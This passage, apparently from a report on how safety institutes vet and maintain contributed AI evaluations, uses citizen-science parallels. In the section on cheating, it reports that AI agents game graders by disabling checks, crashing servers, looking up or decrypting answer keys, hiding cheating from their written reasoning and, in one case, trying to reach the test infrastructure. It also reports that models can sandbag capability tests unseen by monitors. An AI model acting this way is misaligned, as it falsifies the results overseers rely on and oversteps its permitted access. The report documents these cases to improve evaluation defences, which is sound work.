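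A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that the model can hide its abilities, but not that it does so unprompted.

### Agents that game the scorer

An agent with tools can also raise its score by cheating during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched logs from its past runs for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how its makers had implemented it. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer instead of working it out, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

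| Evaluation | What agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, on fixing bugs | Looked at or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, on exploiting known vulnerabilities | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability | At least 4.8% |

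Most of these rates are too low to change a decision, but the last one could matter. If an agent's reported success rate were 20%, removing 4.8 points would cut it by nearly a quarter. Cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that doesn't cheat can score lower than an equally capable one that does.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, counting both failed and successful attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Staff therefore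 read the logs by hand before publishing capability results. As far as they know, no cheating has inflated a published result, but they can't rule out having missed a case.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST's *Background* cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made common tests impossible to pass honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear trend in its own tests and thinks training methods matter more. Both results may be right, since an impossible task leaves a model no honest way to succeed.

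Open publication makes some of this cheating easier. NIST reports that the data company Scale AI caught models looking up answers online, and that their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, the website that hosts many of the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. But the test's public repository also held the logs behind its leaderboard, so outsiders could assess how much this loophole had affected the rankings, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

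*How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes a deliberate attack in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent tests without solving a single task. This shows how weak the scorers were, but CAISI's logs are better evidence of how much ordinary models exploit them.

CAISI has since cut off internet access in its coding tests. In its hacking tests, agents can now only install software packages and visit approved websites. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules, so an agent that crashes the server without exploiting the vulnerability now fails. It uses several AI reviewers to search the logs and gives them the intended solution, which makes shortcuts easier to spot.

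Contributors could add a few impossible items to an agent test, since any pass would be a sign of gaming. AISI once created such an item by accident when it misconfigured a hacking task. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. It did no damage, but the case is a good reason to use impossible items only on isolated machines.

### Contributors with something to gain

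A company can submit a test that overstates its model's ability without faking anything. Suppose it writes ten fair tests of 200 items each, and its model's true score is 80%. The standard error of each score is about 2.8 points, so the highest of the ten will on average be about 4.4 points too high. If the company contributes only the test with that score, the model scores about 84%, and a reviewer who reads every item will find nothing wrong. Testing the model on new items written to the same specification would remove the advantage.

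Companies also choose what to report about existing tests. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI changed several published figures after announcing GPT-6 Astra. Some changes improved Astra's results, and others worsened those of Anthropic's models. These may have been honest corrections, but readers can't tell without the logs.

Funding can also create this problem. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. A conflict-of-interest statement should therefore disclose who paid for a test, who has seen the items, and whether the contributor discarded any versions. An institute can use the statement to decide which results to check with independent items, though the conflict remains.

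Public leaderboards can also be manipulated. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Min and colleagues showed in simulations that a few hundred coordinated votes could move a model up the ranking. If two equally good models have split 1,000 votes, another 100 votes for one of them raise its share from 50% to about 55%. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would have been about two standard errors too high by chance. An institute shouldn't use such rankings as evidence of safety. If it lets outsiders vote on labels or faults, it should know who they are.

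The most direct attack is malicious code. Running a contributed evaluation means running a stranger's program, possibly on a machine that holds passwords or gives access to an unreleased model. AI has made it easier to invent a plausible contributor. Forkast reports that, in simulations by the British institute, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. Restricting who may submit code helps, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an approved contributor's account.

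Institutes should therefore run contributed code on a disposable machine with no passwords and no more network access than it needs. Inspect AI can confine the tested model's actions to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. But the contributor's solver and scorer normally run outside the sandbox, in the program that holds the access keys, so they need their own isolation. Isolation also protects outsiders from the model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which the institute gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

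### Bad-faith records in citizen science

Citizen science projects also receive invented records. To catch them, the projects mostly rely on the checks they use for honest mistakes: filters, experts, photographs and messages to the observer. These checks work against implausible inventions, but Streby and colleagues used fake birdwatchers to show that eBird accepts plausible ones.

Comparing records can expose a fraud that isn't visible in any single record. Between the 1890s and 1930, collectors bought a remarkable number of rare birds supposedly shot near Hastings, on England's south coast, many of which had passed through a local taxidermist's shop. The statistician John Nelder compared the Hastings records with those from neighbouring areas and later years, and found far too many rarities. The journal *British Birds* then rejected hundreds of the Hastings records in 1962. An institute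 could similarly compare a contributor's test with independent tests of the same ability, and investigate if one company's model does well only on the contributor's test.

The low rate of fraud in volunteer bird counts is no reason for an institute to trust evaluations from interested parties. Money probably explains the Hastings fraud, since rare British specimens fetched high prices. Today, a birdwatcher who invents a sighting usually gains only a longer personal list. Some volunteers have more at stake, such as a landowner whose building plans depend on the absence of a protected newt, but they are exceptions. AI companies normally have a conflict of interest, because a good score can attract customers and a bad one can delay a release. A false sighting is also only one record among many, while a dishonest scorer affects every result from its test.

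### Keeping tests secret and what it costs

Held-out items are the best protection against memorisation, but splitting a small test makes the scores less precise. If the nurse keeps 100 of her 200 items secret, the standard error of an 82% score rises from 2.7 to 3.8 points. Someone also has to guard the secret items. An institute that tests a model through the company's own service sends the company the questions and has to rely on a promise not to keep them. It can avoid this if the company lets it run the model on the institute's own machines.

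Abbas and colleagues found it hard to obtain results on private test items for Inspect Evals because each research group restricts access differently. They call for one trusted central procedure, and a safety institute would be a natural candidate to run it.

Outsiders can contribute test questions whose answers are not yet public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results for it. Models can't have learned the answers from published work, but 21 results make a very small test, and OpenAI holds the test used on its own models. An institute could collect unpublished results in the same way and keep them from every developer.

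Canary strings take less effort. A canary is a long random string that the makers of a test put in its files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when somebody copies an item into a blog post without the string. A model that can reproduce the canary has almost certainly been trained on a file that contained it, but failure to reproduce it doesn't rule out training on the items.

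Encrypting the answers prevents accidental copying, but a capable agent with internet access can decrypt them if it finds the key. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers in two of 1,266 problems. In nine others, it found leaked answers in public sources. Encryption had evidently stopped most of the leaks.

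All secrecy reduces outside scrutiny. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. If the makers had kept everything secret, models might still be losing marks for correct answers because of errors in the answer key. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an institute chose its test items fairly, and a company that disputes a bad result can't examine the items.

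An institute can recover some of this scrutiny by publishing a random half of the items. If outsiders find five wrong labels among 100 public items, about 5% of the secret labels are probably wrong too, though the rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Outside reviewers can read the secret half under a confidentiality agreement. NIST also suggests sharing logs from a representative subset of tasks. Once the institute has replaced a test, it can publish the remaining items and logs. Others can then check old results, but too late to affect decisions already made.

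How much of a test an institute keeps secret should depend on how many people could correct it. An English hacking test has plenty of qualified reviewers, so an institute can hold back half of it and still find people to check that half. A first test in Yoruba may depend on a volunteer finding it online to correct errors such as a mistranslated remedy. Publishing most of that test is probably worth the risk of contamination, as long as the institute keeps a small set of items private to check whether models have memorised the rest.

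## Keeping contributed evaluations correct over time

An evaluation can start giving wrong scores without anyone editing it. The nurse's poisoning evaluation depends on software libraries, a testing framework, a model that judges replies, and current medical advice. Other people can change any of these after an institute has accepted the evaluation.

### How a sound test goes wrong

Most evaluations use code from general-purpose libraries, whose developers update them for their own reasons. In its 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact reported that some evaluations in Inspect Evals stopped working when Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0 of its software. It added that evaluations can also start behaving differently without anyone noticing. An institute that misses such a change may publish a wrong score.

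Updates to the testing framework can have the same effect. Inspect AI's developers recently fixed a fault that cut off long replies from Google's Gemini models at an output cap. If a Gemini model usually mentions the poison helpline near the end of a long reply, its score could rise after this update while other companies' models score the same as before. An institute that didn't know about the fix might conclude that Gemini had become safer. Users can't easily avoid such updates, because newer versions of the evaluations require newer versions of the framework. Between late September and late November 2026, Inspect Evals raised its minimum supported version of Inspect AI from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285.

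The material an evaluation depends on can also disappear. The catalogue that Arcadia Impact helped build still lists MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, with a note that the dataset is no longer online because of a copyright complaint. MLE-Bench, which tests whether agents can build machine-learning systems, draws on 75 online competitions. In February 2026 its maintainers made it skip one about identifying right whales because that competition was no longer available.

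Correct answers can go out of date as well. A poison helpline may close, or doctors may change their advice. The safety institutes' prompt about copying *The Waste Land* would have been a fair test in Canada until the copyright expired there in 2016. If an AI judge does the scoring, its provider may withdraw it, and a stricter replacement would lower every model's score.

Even a test that stays correct can stop being useful once models score close to the maximum. On a 200-item test, models that score 98% and 99% differ by two items. Authors also leave, and a volunteer who ported an evaluation during a five-week cohort may have moved on by the time someone finds its first fault.

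### From open contributions to approved contributors

When UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, it invited outsiders to submit new evaluations, and maintainers added the accepted code to one shared package. By May 2026, the maintainers had decided they couldn't maintain more than 120 evaluations this way, because of two conflicts.

One trade-off was between stability and ease of use. Suppose the poisoning evaluation needs version 3 of a library and a hacking test needs version 4. A user who installs both in the same package can have only one of these versions. If the maintainers require an exact version for each evaluation, the two conflict, and if they leave the version open, scores may drift. Separate environments would prevent this, but Inspect Evals found that they were still too awkward for users and developers. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows faster than the number of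 evaluations, from 4,005 pairs with 90 evaluations to 7,140 with 120.

The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. Users want reliable evaluations, but requiring every contributor to do thorough checks made contributing too hard.

The maintainers of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, had similar trouble with their shared collection. They moved its contents into the authors' repositories and set up a central index. Inspect Evals adopted the same arrangement when it opened its register on 8 May 2026, but left the older evaluations in the shared package. The register largely solves the first conflict, since users install each listed evaluation separately and an update to one can't break another. It resolves the second conflict mainly in favour of accessibility.

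At first, outsiders could still repair the older evaluations. After the May change, Inspect Evals revised its contributor guide, which welcomed bug fixes from the community and explained how to submit them. Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from approved contributors and asks everyone else for run logs. This rule already appears in Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, so it was introduced between May and late September 2026.

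The maintainers gave no reason when they announced the rule, but a likely one is the amount of AI-written code that open-source projects now receive. According to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, the drawing-software project tldraw began automatically closing all outside code submissions in January 2026. An agent can write a plausible fix in seconds, but a maintainer may need an hour to check whether it is right, or whether there was a fault at all. A run log helps the maintainer check that the fault was real. Security may be another reason, since attackers can also submit code.

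The rule moves work from volunteers to maintainers. A volunteer who noticed that the poisoning scorer rejected "don't make him sick" could once have submitted the corrected line. Now she submits evidence, and someone on the approved list has to write the correction. A paramedic who spots a wrong label in Yoruba may never have run the software and so have no log to upload. An institute may be unable to share a log from an unreleased model and would first have to reproduce the fault on a public model.

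### What upkeep costs

The most detailed figures on the cost of this work come from a funding request that Arcadia Impact published in autumn 2025 on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Arcadia had managed Inspect Evals under contract to the British institute since January of that year. For September to November, it asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but got enough for only 1.2. It attributed the shortfall to the institute's budget limits and a new requirement to pay value-added tax out of the contract. It expected to receive £53,000 for the three months.

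Arcadia Impact aimed to respond to every code submission and fault report within three days. It calculated from past records that doing so more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 engineering hours, apparently per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The library then held about 90 evaluations, so 45 hours would allow about half an hour a week for each, and that time also had to cover reviewing new contributions.

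An organisation asking for money has an incentive to make its shortfall look large. Arcadia Impact set the three-day target itself. It also said slow responses were a significant problem for users, yet some of the contributors whose statements it attached praised the speed of its reviews, and one said they usually took less than a day. However, the 68 hours did not allow for urgent requests or growing demand, and the British institute could easily have contradicted a false claim about the contract.

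The appeal reached its target of $50,000, enough to bring the team to about three full-time staff until the end of November. One donor, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote that a larger funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. By September 2026 a London nonprofit called Generality Labs had taken over maintenance. The package still names the UK AI Security Institute as its author, so a user could assume that civil servants maintain it. Jay, head of technology and standards for the library when Arcadia Impact ran it, called its structure "pretty confusing" and said the developers were remote contractors.

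Citizen science projects have often run on less money than Arcadia Impact's contract, which was worth about $70,000 for a single quarter. In the survey by Wiggins and colleagues, the median project had an annual budget of $35,000 and one paid full-time post, which some projects split among several people. These figures are not adjusted for inflation since 2011. The work also differs, since a rain gauge from 2011 probably still measures rain correctly but software that old may not run.

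The median project in operation was nine years old, which suggests that a small staff can keep a programme going for a long time. But the survey reached projects that still existed, so it can't show how many had closed for lack of money. Many of these projects combined grants, donated staff time and private gifts, and some had as many as five sources of funding. A project with five funders can more easily survive losing one than Inspect Evals could have survived losing its contract.

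### Telling old scores from new ones

Correcting an evaluation makes its earlier scores out of date. Suppose an institute tested a model in 2025 and it passed 140 of the 200 poisoning items, or 70%. In 2026 the maintainers discover that the scorer rejects safe replies with unusual wording, and they fix it. They run the new scorer on the stored replies from 2025, and 156 now pass, or 78%. The institute then tests a newer model, which scores 76%, higher than the original 2025 score but lower than the corrected one.

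| Model | Replies from | Scorer | Evaluation version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2025 | Original | 1-A | 70% |
| Older | 2025 | Corrected | 2-A | 78% |
| Newer | 2026 | Corrected | 2-A | 76% |

With the same scorer, the newer model is two points behind the older one, and with 200 items a gap that small could easily be chance. But anyone who compares the newer model's 76% with the 70% in the institute's old report will think models now give better advice.

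The version labels in the table follow the scheme in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*. Maintainers raise the number when a change could make scores incomparable, such as a bug fix, a new scoring rule, or different items or prompts. They change the letter when users have to run the evaluation differently, such as when a setting is renamed. Scores from 2-A and 2-B are comparable, but scores from 1-A and 2-A may not be. Inspect AI stores the label in each run's log, and the maintainers describe every change in a public changelog.

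The package as a whole has a separate version number, which can mislead people. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a corrected scorer as a "patch", the smallest kind of update, and the removal of an evaluation as a major change. Many programmers install patches without reading about them, so an institute that watched only the package number could miss the correction that moved its model's score from 70% to 78%.

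Even the evaluation's own label covers only changes that the maintainers know about. If a company updates the AI judge without announcing it, the label stays at 2-A. The institute should also record the exact versions of the model, the judge, the code and the libraries, along with the prompt, the settings and the number of items that failed to run. Above all, it should keep the model's replies. Without them, it would have to run the older model again to get the 78%, and the developer may have withdrawn that model.

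After Virginia's Save-Our-Streams programme began recording counts, analysts could in principle still apply the old presence-only rule to the new data, but they couldn't recover counts from the old records. Similarly, an institute can't recover a model's replies from their scores, though it can score saved replies at any time.

The institute also can't add eight points to every old score, although one fixed correction worked for most of the oxygen readings in Denton. Correcting the scorer wouldn't change the score of a model that always used the expected wording, but it might add 20 points for a model that rarely did.

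Rescoring stored replies works only if the scorer is the only thing that changed. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench to illustrate a change that rescoring can't correct for. In February 2026, its maintainers raised the time limit for each item to six minutes. In the illustration, GPT-4o scores 90.9% before the change and GPT-5 scores 95.5% after it. Some or all of the gain could come from the extra time, and with standard errors of 6.1 and 4.4 points, it could also be chance. To compare the models on the same version, the institute can run GPT-4o again on the new version or install the old one and run GPT-5 on it.

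Going back to the old version often takes less work if the institute has already tested many models on it. This is reasonable when the change was a longer time limit, but not when the change corrected a faulty scorer. Both models would then be scored with the same fault, and the one that words its answers less conventionally would lose more marks.

### Checking again after changes, and retiring a test

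Before submitting a fix to Inspect Evals, a contributor has to test the changed code and try the evaluation on a few items (the guide's example command runs ten). If a change altered the verdict on 16 of the 200 poisoning replies, a random sample of ten would miss all 16 about 43% of the time.

An institute can check for silent changes more reliably by running the scorer on the same 200 stored replies every week. If a verdict changes although nobody has edited the scorer, something the scorer depends on must have changed. This check takes almost no computing power when the scorer is ordinary code. An AI judge may change a few verdicts from one run to the next anyway, so the institute would first need to know how many changes are normal. The check can't detect changes in how the framework sends questions or cuts off replies. To find those, the institute could occasionally run the whole evaluation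 on an open-weight model kept on its own machines, because nobody else can update that copy.

Contributors can prevent some changes by pinning a dataset, which means pointing to one exact version of it. But a pinned dataset can still disappear, as MATH did. Pinning also preserves mistakes. An evaluation pinned to the first edition of Humanity's Last Exam would keep marking correct answers wrong even after the exam's makers had fixed the errors. Someone therefore has to check for corrections from time to time and decide whether to adopt them. Adopting a correction requires a new version number and more reruns.

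If an evaluation's material is no longer available, or most of its answers are out of date, the maintainers may do better to retire it. They should still keep its code and logs, since people may, years later, question a report that relied on it. An evaluation that has become too easy can still help users check that they have set up a new model correctly. According to Arcadia Impact, users run the library's tests for this purpose before a testing exercise begins. If a strong model scores 60% on school arithmetic, the connection to the model is probably faulty.

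### Keeping conflicting results side by side

Laboratories don't all update at the same time, so scores from different versions of an evaluation will keep circulating under the same name. *Every Eval Ever* has a common format for recording these scores. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, whether they also made that model, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to read the score. A contributor can also attach every prompt and reply.

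Nobody can edit a record after the repository has accepted it. If it contains an error, contributors add a correction or a retraction, and the original stays. Both the 70% and the 78% would therefore remain in the repository, and a reader could see that they came from different scorers. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one record and 48.8 in another because the testers had used different frameworks.

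The repository can also expose changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. The researchers behind it reran 14 tests on three models and compared the results, item by item, with the official records from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. They couldn't compare results for one test because the same instructions had selected different items, which they traced to a change in the order of the rows in the data-processing software. In another test, the official records contained empty replies from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the new run produced real replies and low but non-zero scores. Someone who saw only the averages might have attributed both differences to chance.

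The records often lack the details that would explain a conflict. For 98% of individual results, the record omits the service or software that ran the model. The repository accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results. It now holds about 229,000 results, according to EvalEval, the research group that hosts it. Rerunning them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The repository's software checks that each record is formatted correctly, but it can't verify the score. Keeping every score also lets a company quote whichever one suits it. Before looking at the scores, an institute should decide which records it will use, for example only those that come from the current version of an evaluation and include all the replies.

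### Who looks after a test when its author stops

A central team can fix a shared problem once for everybody. When Hugging Face changes its software, one engineer who understands the change can repair every affected evaluation, while 50 separate authors would each have to notice it and work out what to do. Inspect Evals also runs automated tests on its shared package. By contrast, the template that Generality Labs offers to outside authors automatically checks only code style and packaging by default. Authors have to run the tests on their own computers, so testing ends if they stop maintaining the evaluation.

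Inspect Evals repeats its checks when somebody proposes a change to an entry, so an abandoned evaluation could look the same in the register as a maintained one for years. If its author deleted the repository, a user who tried to install it might be the first to find out.

Central upkeep can also fail, and everyone who relies on it then loses it at once. Codenote reports that Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained 84 Python projects, announced that it was shutting down. Arcadia Impact expected that it might have to stop nearly all its reviews and repairs if its appeal failed.

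An institute can control when an evaluation changes by keeping its own copy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute did this with *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended copy of a test that researchers at ETH Zurich had built. However, its staff have to transfer any later corrections from the original, and people may compare scores from the two versions because their names are so similar.

It would probably be most practical for institutes to pay a central team to maintain the evaluations they use most, and to leave the others with their authors. Forty-five hours a week allows only half an hour for each of 90 evaluations, but more than two hours for each of 20. The register could show when each author-maintained evaluation last ran successfully, so that users would recognise an abandoned one.

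This arrangement is not enough for a small-language test. If the person who wrote the Yoruba poisoning evaluation takes a new job, the central team could keep the code running for years without knowing that a hospital named in the answers has closed, or that doctors now treat kerosene poisoning differently. The evaluation would run without errors and look well maintained, so users would have little reason to doubt it.

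A Yoruba speaker with medical knowledge therefore has to reread it regularly. Reading the 20 emergency items and 59 others chosen at random, at five minutes each, would take her less than seven hours a year. At £50 an hour, that would cost about £330. Doing the same for 20 languages would cost about £6,600, an eighth of what Arcadia Impact's contract with the British institute was worth for three months.

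Finding the speaker may be harder than paying her. When an institute accepts a test, it should ask the author to name a possible successor, while the author is still easy to reach. It should also get permission for other people to correct the items, and a short note explaining the choice of each disputed label. If nobody can take over, the maintainers could add a line to the test's label, such as "No Yoruba speaker has read this test since March 2026", and keep looking for a successor. Deleting such tests after a fixed period would mostly remove tests in languages that have no others.

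## What public bodies let outside evidence decide

A test too weak to justify a fine may still be good enough to show that a model is connected properly. Agencies that receive volunteers' data also have to decide which uses the data is good enough for, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has described its approach in detail.

### Grading the checks by the use

EPA's *Handbook for Citizen Science Quality Assurance and Documentation* (2019), a guide for groups that collect environmental data with volunteers, sorts projects by what people will do with the data. A class that looks for frogs in a pond is increasing public understanding. A group that counts fish upstream of a demolished dam is doing a scientific study. If a state uses volunteers' readings to decide whether to regulate a smelter, it is using them for legal or policy action.

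The handbook has templates for 19 parts of a quality plan. For projects that aim at public understanding, EPA recommends ten of them, including those for the question, the volunteers' training and the way they collect data. For scientific studies it recommends all 19, which adds records of who handled each sample, how the group calibrated its equipment and how it managed the data. For legal and policy action it "strongly" recommends all 19 and expects more work on each, such as more frequent calibration and more intensive training. Regulators also often have to use approved measuring methods or show that another method is equivalent. EPA therefore expects volunteers' ozone readings to serve mostly for screening rather than regulatory decisions.

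Completing every template does not guarantee that anyone will act on a group's data, because EPA has sole discretion over how much it uses them.

The approach is still in force. EPA's *Quality Assurance Handbook and Toolkit for Participatory Science Projects*, a web page last updated in March 2026, still offers the 2019 handbook. The handbook isn't meant for projects that EPA funds, which need an approved plan. EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Guidance* (2025) covers work done by or for the agency, including work by volunteer organisations. Like the 2002 version it replaced, it calls for more documentation when a project carries greater risk, when somebody may challenge it in court, or when a wrong decision would do more damage. EPA's field work procedure (2025) exempts educational monitoring and the loan of equipment to volunteers. It is less clear who would revise the handbook, because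 several of its contributors worked in or with EPA's research office. The agency has since closed that office, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026), an entry in a federal policy tracker.

### Volunteers' litter counts in an official statistic

Ghana used volunteers' data in a statistic it reports to the United Nations. Indicator 14.1.1b of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals measures plastic in the sea, and countries can report it as the number of plastic items per square kilometre of beach. In *The contributions of citizen science to SDG monitoring and reporting*, Fraisl, See and colleagues (2023) describe how Ghana became the first country to report this indicator with citizen science data. Many of them took part in the project, and they present it as a success.

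They first worked out what the global method required, then looked for existing data. They found that volunteers in Ghana had been counting litter for years at beach clean-ups run under the International Coastal Cleanup, a programme of the US charity Ocean Conservancy. Finally, Ghana's statistical office and environment agency checked the data, with help from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), Ocean Conservancy and the local groups that had run the clean-ups.

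The officials decided to report a year only if it had more than one clean-up and sites in at least two places. They had only one clean-up on record for 2020 until they asked the local groups, which supplied data on two more. They also reviewed the litter categories to decide which items contain plastic in Ghana, and checked for outliers. Ghana's figures entered the UN database in September 2021 and replaced the estimates for 2016 and 2017 that UNEP had published from the same programme's unvalidated data.

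The officials left out all the data for 2018 until they could better understand a microplastics study from that year. The study reported more than 72 million pieces of litter from Ghana's beaches, over six times as many as the volunteers had recorded in the other four years together.

The figures they accepted have a larger problem. Volunteers had recorded the length of beach they covered but not the width, and the indicator needs an area. The officials assumed a width of one metre, in line with the global guidance. Fraisl and colleagues explain this as the strip that each volunteer searches, but in the calculation the whole group gets a single one-metre strip:

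$$\text{items per km}^2 = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \text{plastic items}}{\text{length in metres} \times 1}.$$

At one clean-up in 2020, 220 volunteers covered 450 metres of beach and collected 132,264 plastic items. Under the formula, the cleaned area is 450 square metres, about two per volunteer, and the density is 294 items per square metre. If the volunteers actually cleaned a strip 20 metres wide, the density was about 15 items per square metre.

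The reported figure therefore depends heavily on how many people turn up.

| Year | Volunteers | Length cleaned | Plastic items per volunteer | Reported items per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,757 | 30.7 km | 587 | 33.6 million |
| 2017 | 1,873 | 27.8 km | 844 | 56.9 million |
| 2019 | 7,864 | 38.8 km | 887 | 179.8 million |
| 2020 | 1,615 | 12.2 km | 1,149 | 152.1 million |

Between 2017 and 2019 the official density more than tripled, but the number of items per volunteer rose by only 5%. Fraisl and colleagues note that the 2019 clean-ups had over four times as many volunteers. Items per volunteer doesn't measure pollution either, because each person can pick up only a limited amount in a morning. These data therefore don't show how much litter there was or how fast it was increasing.

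The officials knew the width was a rough assumption and called the result a proxy. Ocean Conservancy has since changed its forms so that volunteers record the area. But the officials' check had the same weakness as eBird's filter. It caught the year that looked odd but missed the effect of an error common to every year.

In New Zealand, officials took part before data collection began. The charity Sustainable Coastlines developed its litter survey with the environment ministry and the national statistics office, and based it on UN guidelines. Government reports have used the results since 2019, but when Fraisl and colleagues wrote, New Zealand had not yet used them for the UN indicator, so early cooperation had not sped up official reporting there. The advantage of involving officials early is that they can request measurements such as beach width while volunteers can still take them. Fraisl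 and colleagues recommend Ghana's approach where there is no money to start a new programme.

A safety institute that adopts a finished evaluation is in the same position as Ghana. It can check the items and correct the scorer, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. It can avoid some of these gaps by telling contributors beforehand which records it needs, as New Zealand did.

### What safety institutes do with contributed tests

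Arcadia Impact's funding appeal of September 2025 gives the fullest list of uses. Users run contributed tests to check that a new model is set up correctly and to make sense of surprising results. For example, if a model does unusually badly on an institute's private hacking test, staff can give it a public one. A good score on the public test would suggest that something is wrong with the private test or its settings.

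Users also run contributed tests before and after changing a model's prompts or tools, to measure elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. Some faults that would spoil other uses of a test do little harm here. Suppose better tools raise a model's true score from 30 to 45%, but 5% of the labels are wrong and the model's correct answers to those questions are always marked wrong. The reported scores are 28.5 and 42.75%, so the measured gain is 14.25 points instead of 15. But an institute using the same test to check whether the model had reached 45% would wrongly conclude that it had not.

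Other users adapt the code to study other questions, such as whether models can tell when they are being tested. Some follow trends across many evaluations. A member of the British institute's chemical and biological team wrote that the library let him quickly test hypotheses about new models.

Arcadia Impact had also asked users for feedback that month, and received detailed replies from six staff of the British institute and two of CAISI. It reported that users did not trust the implementations and so ran their own quality checks, which took time and repeated others' work. Arcadia Impact was summarising eight people's replies in an appeal for money to improve quality, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The same appeal included a statement from another member of the British institute's staff, who called the library a collection of "high-quality evals". He may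 have been right about most of the evaluations, but an institute that doesn't know which ones are poor still has to check them all.

The institutes' own reports show them checking and repairing outside tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. For the hacking challenges in Cybench, the American staff adapted "the publicly available codebase" and fixed bugs in some challenges. This fits the British staff member's statement that they started from the version in Inspect Evals, though only his word supports that detail. Experts from two other American agencies then read transcripts of the runs and judged how realistic the tasks were. The British staff used 47 challenges they chose themselves, 15 from public sources and 32 private.

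After the report, CAISI realised that agents had found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. UK AISI also went through 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests and found problems such as refusals and faulty tools.

More recent reports show how much institutes now rely on contributed tests. CAISI ran nine main tests of ability on a Chinese open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One was FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI, which CAISI ran using the implementation catalogued on the British institute's Inspect website. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, a gap that could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about three points. For ExploitBench, the test of working attacks on known vulnerabilities, CAISI wrote a new implementation instead. It had built five of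 the other tests itself and keeps one of them private. Its tests of the model's safeguards were also private.

CAISI also repeated two of the developer's published results to rule out mistakes in its own setup. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt the developer recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Its estimates of how models' overall ability has changed over time still include older scores on Humanity's Last Exam, despite the errors in the exam's answers. Those errors probably change the estimates little, because the estimates include so many other tests.

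Institutes sometimes have to rely more heavily on a contributed test. In July 2026, the two institutes had limited means of testing Kimi K3, another Chinese model, because of the way its developer hosted it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models. The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network, and the result was consistent with the estimate, which makes the ranking more credible than one test could.

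Even so, a model's score can differ between reports. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in its own assessment, published earlier the same month. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% with that earlier score would overstate the gap between the models by almost three points.

The choice of tests can matter more than any fault in them. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models and found it about two months behind the leaders on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on a set CAISI had fixed in advance. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private programming test, it scored 44% against 60%. Training on public test items is one possible explanation, but DeepSeek V4 also did much worse on a public set of hacking challenges,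 so whether a test was public or private can't explain the whole difference.

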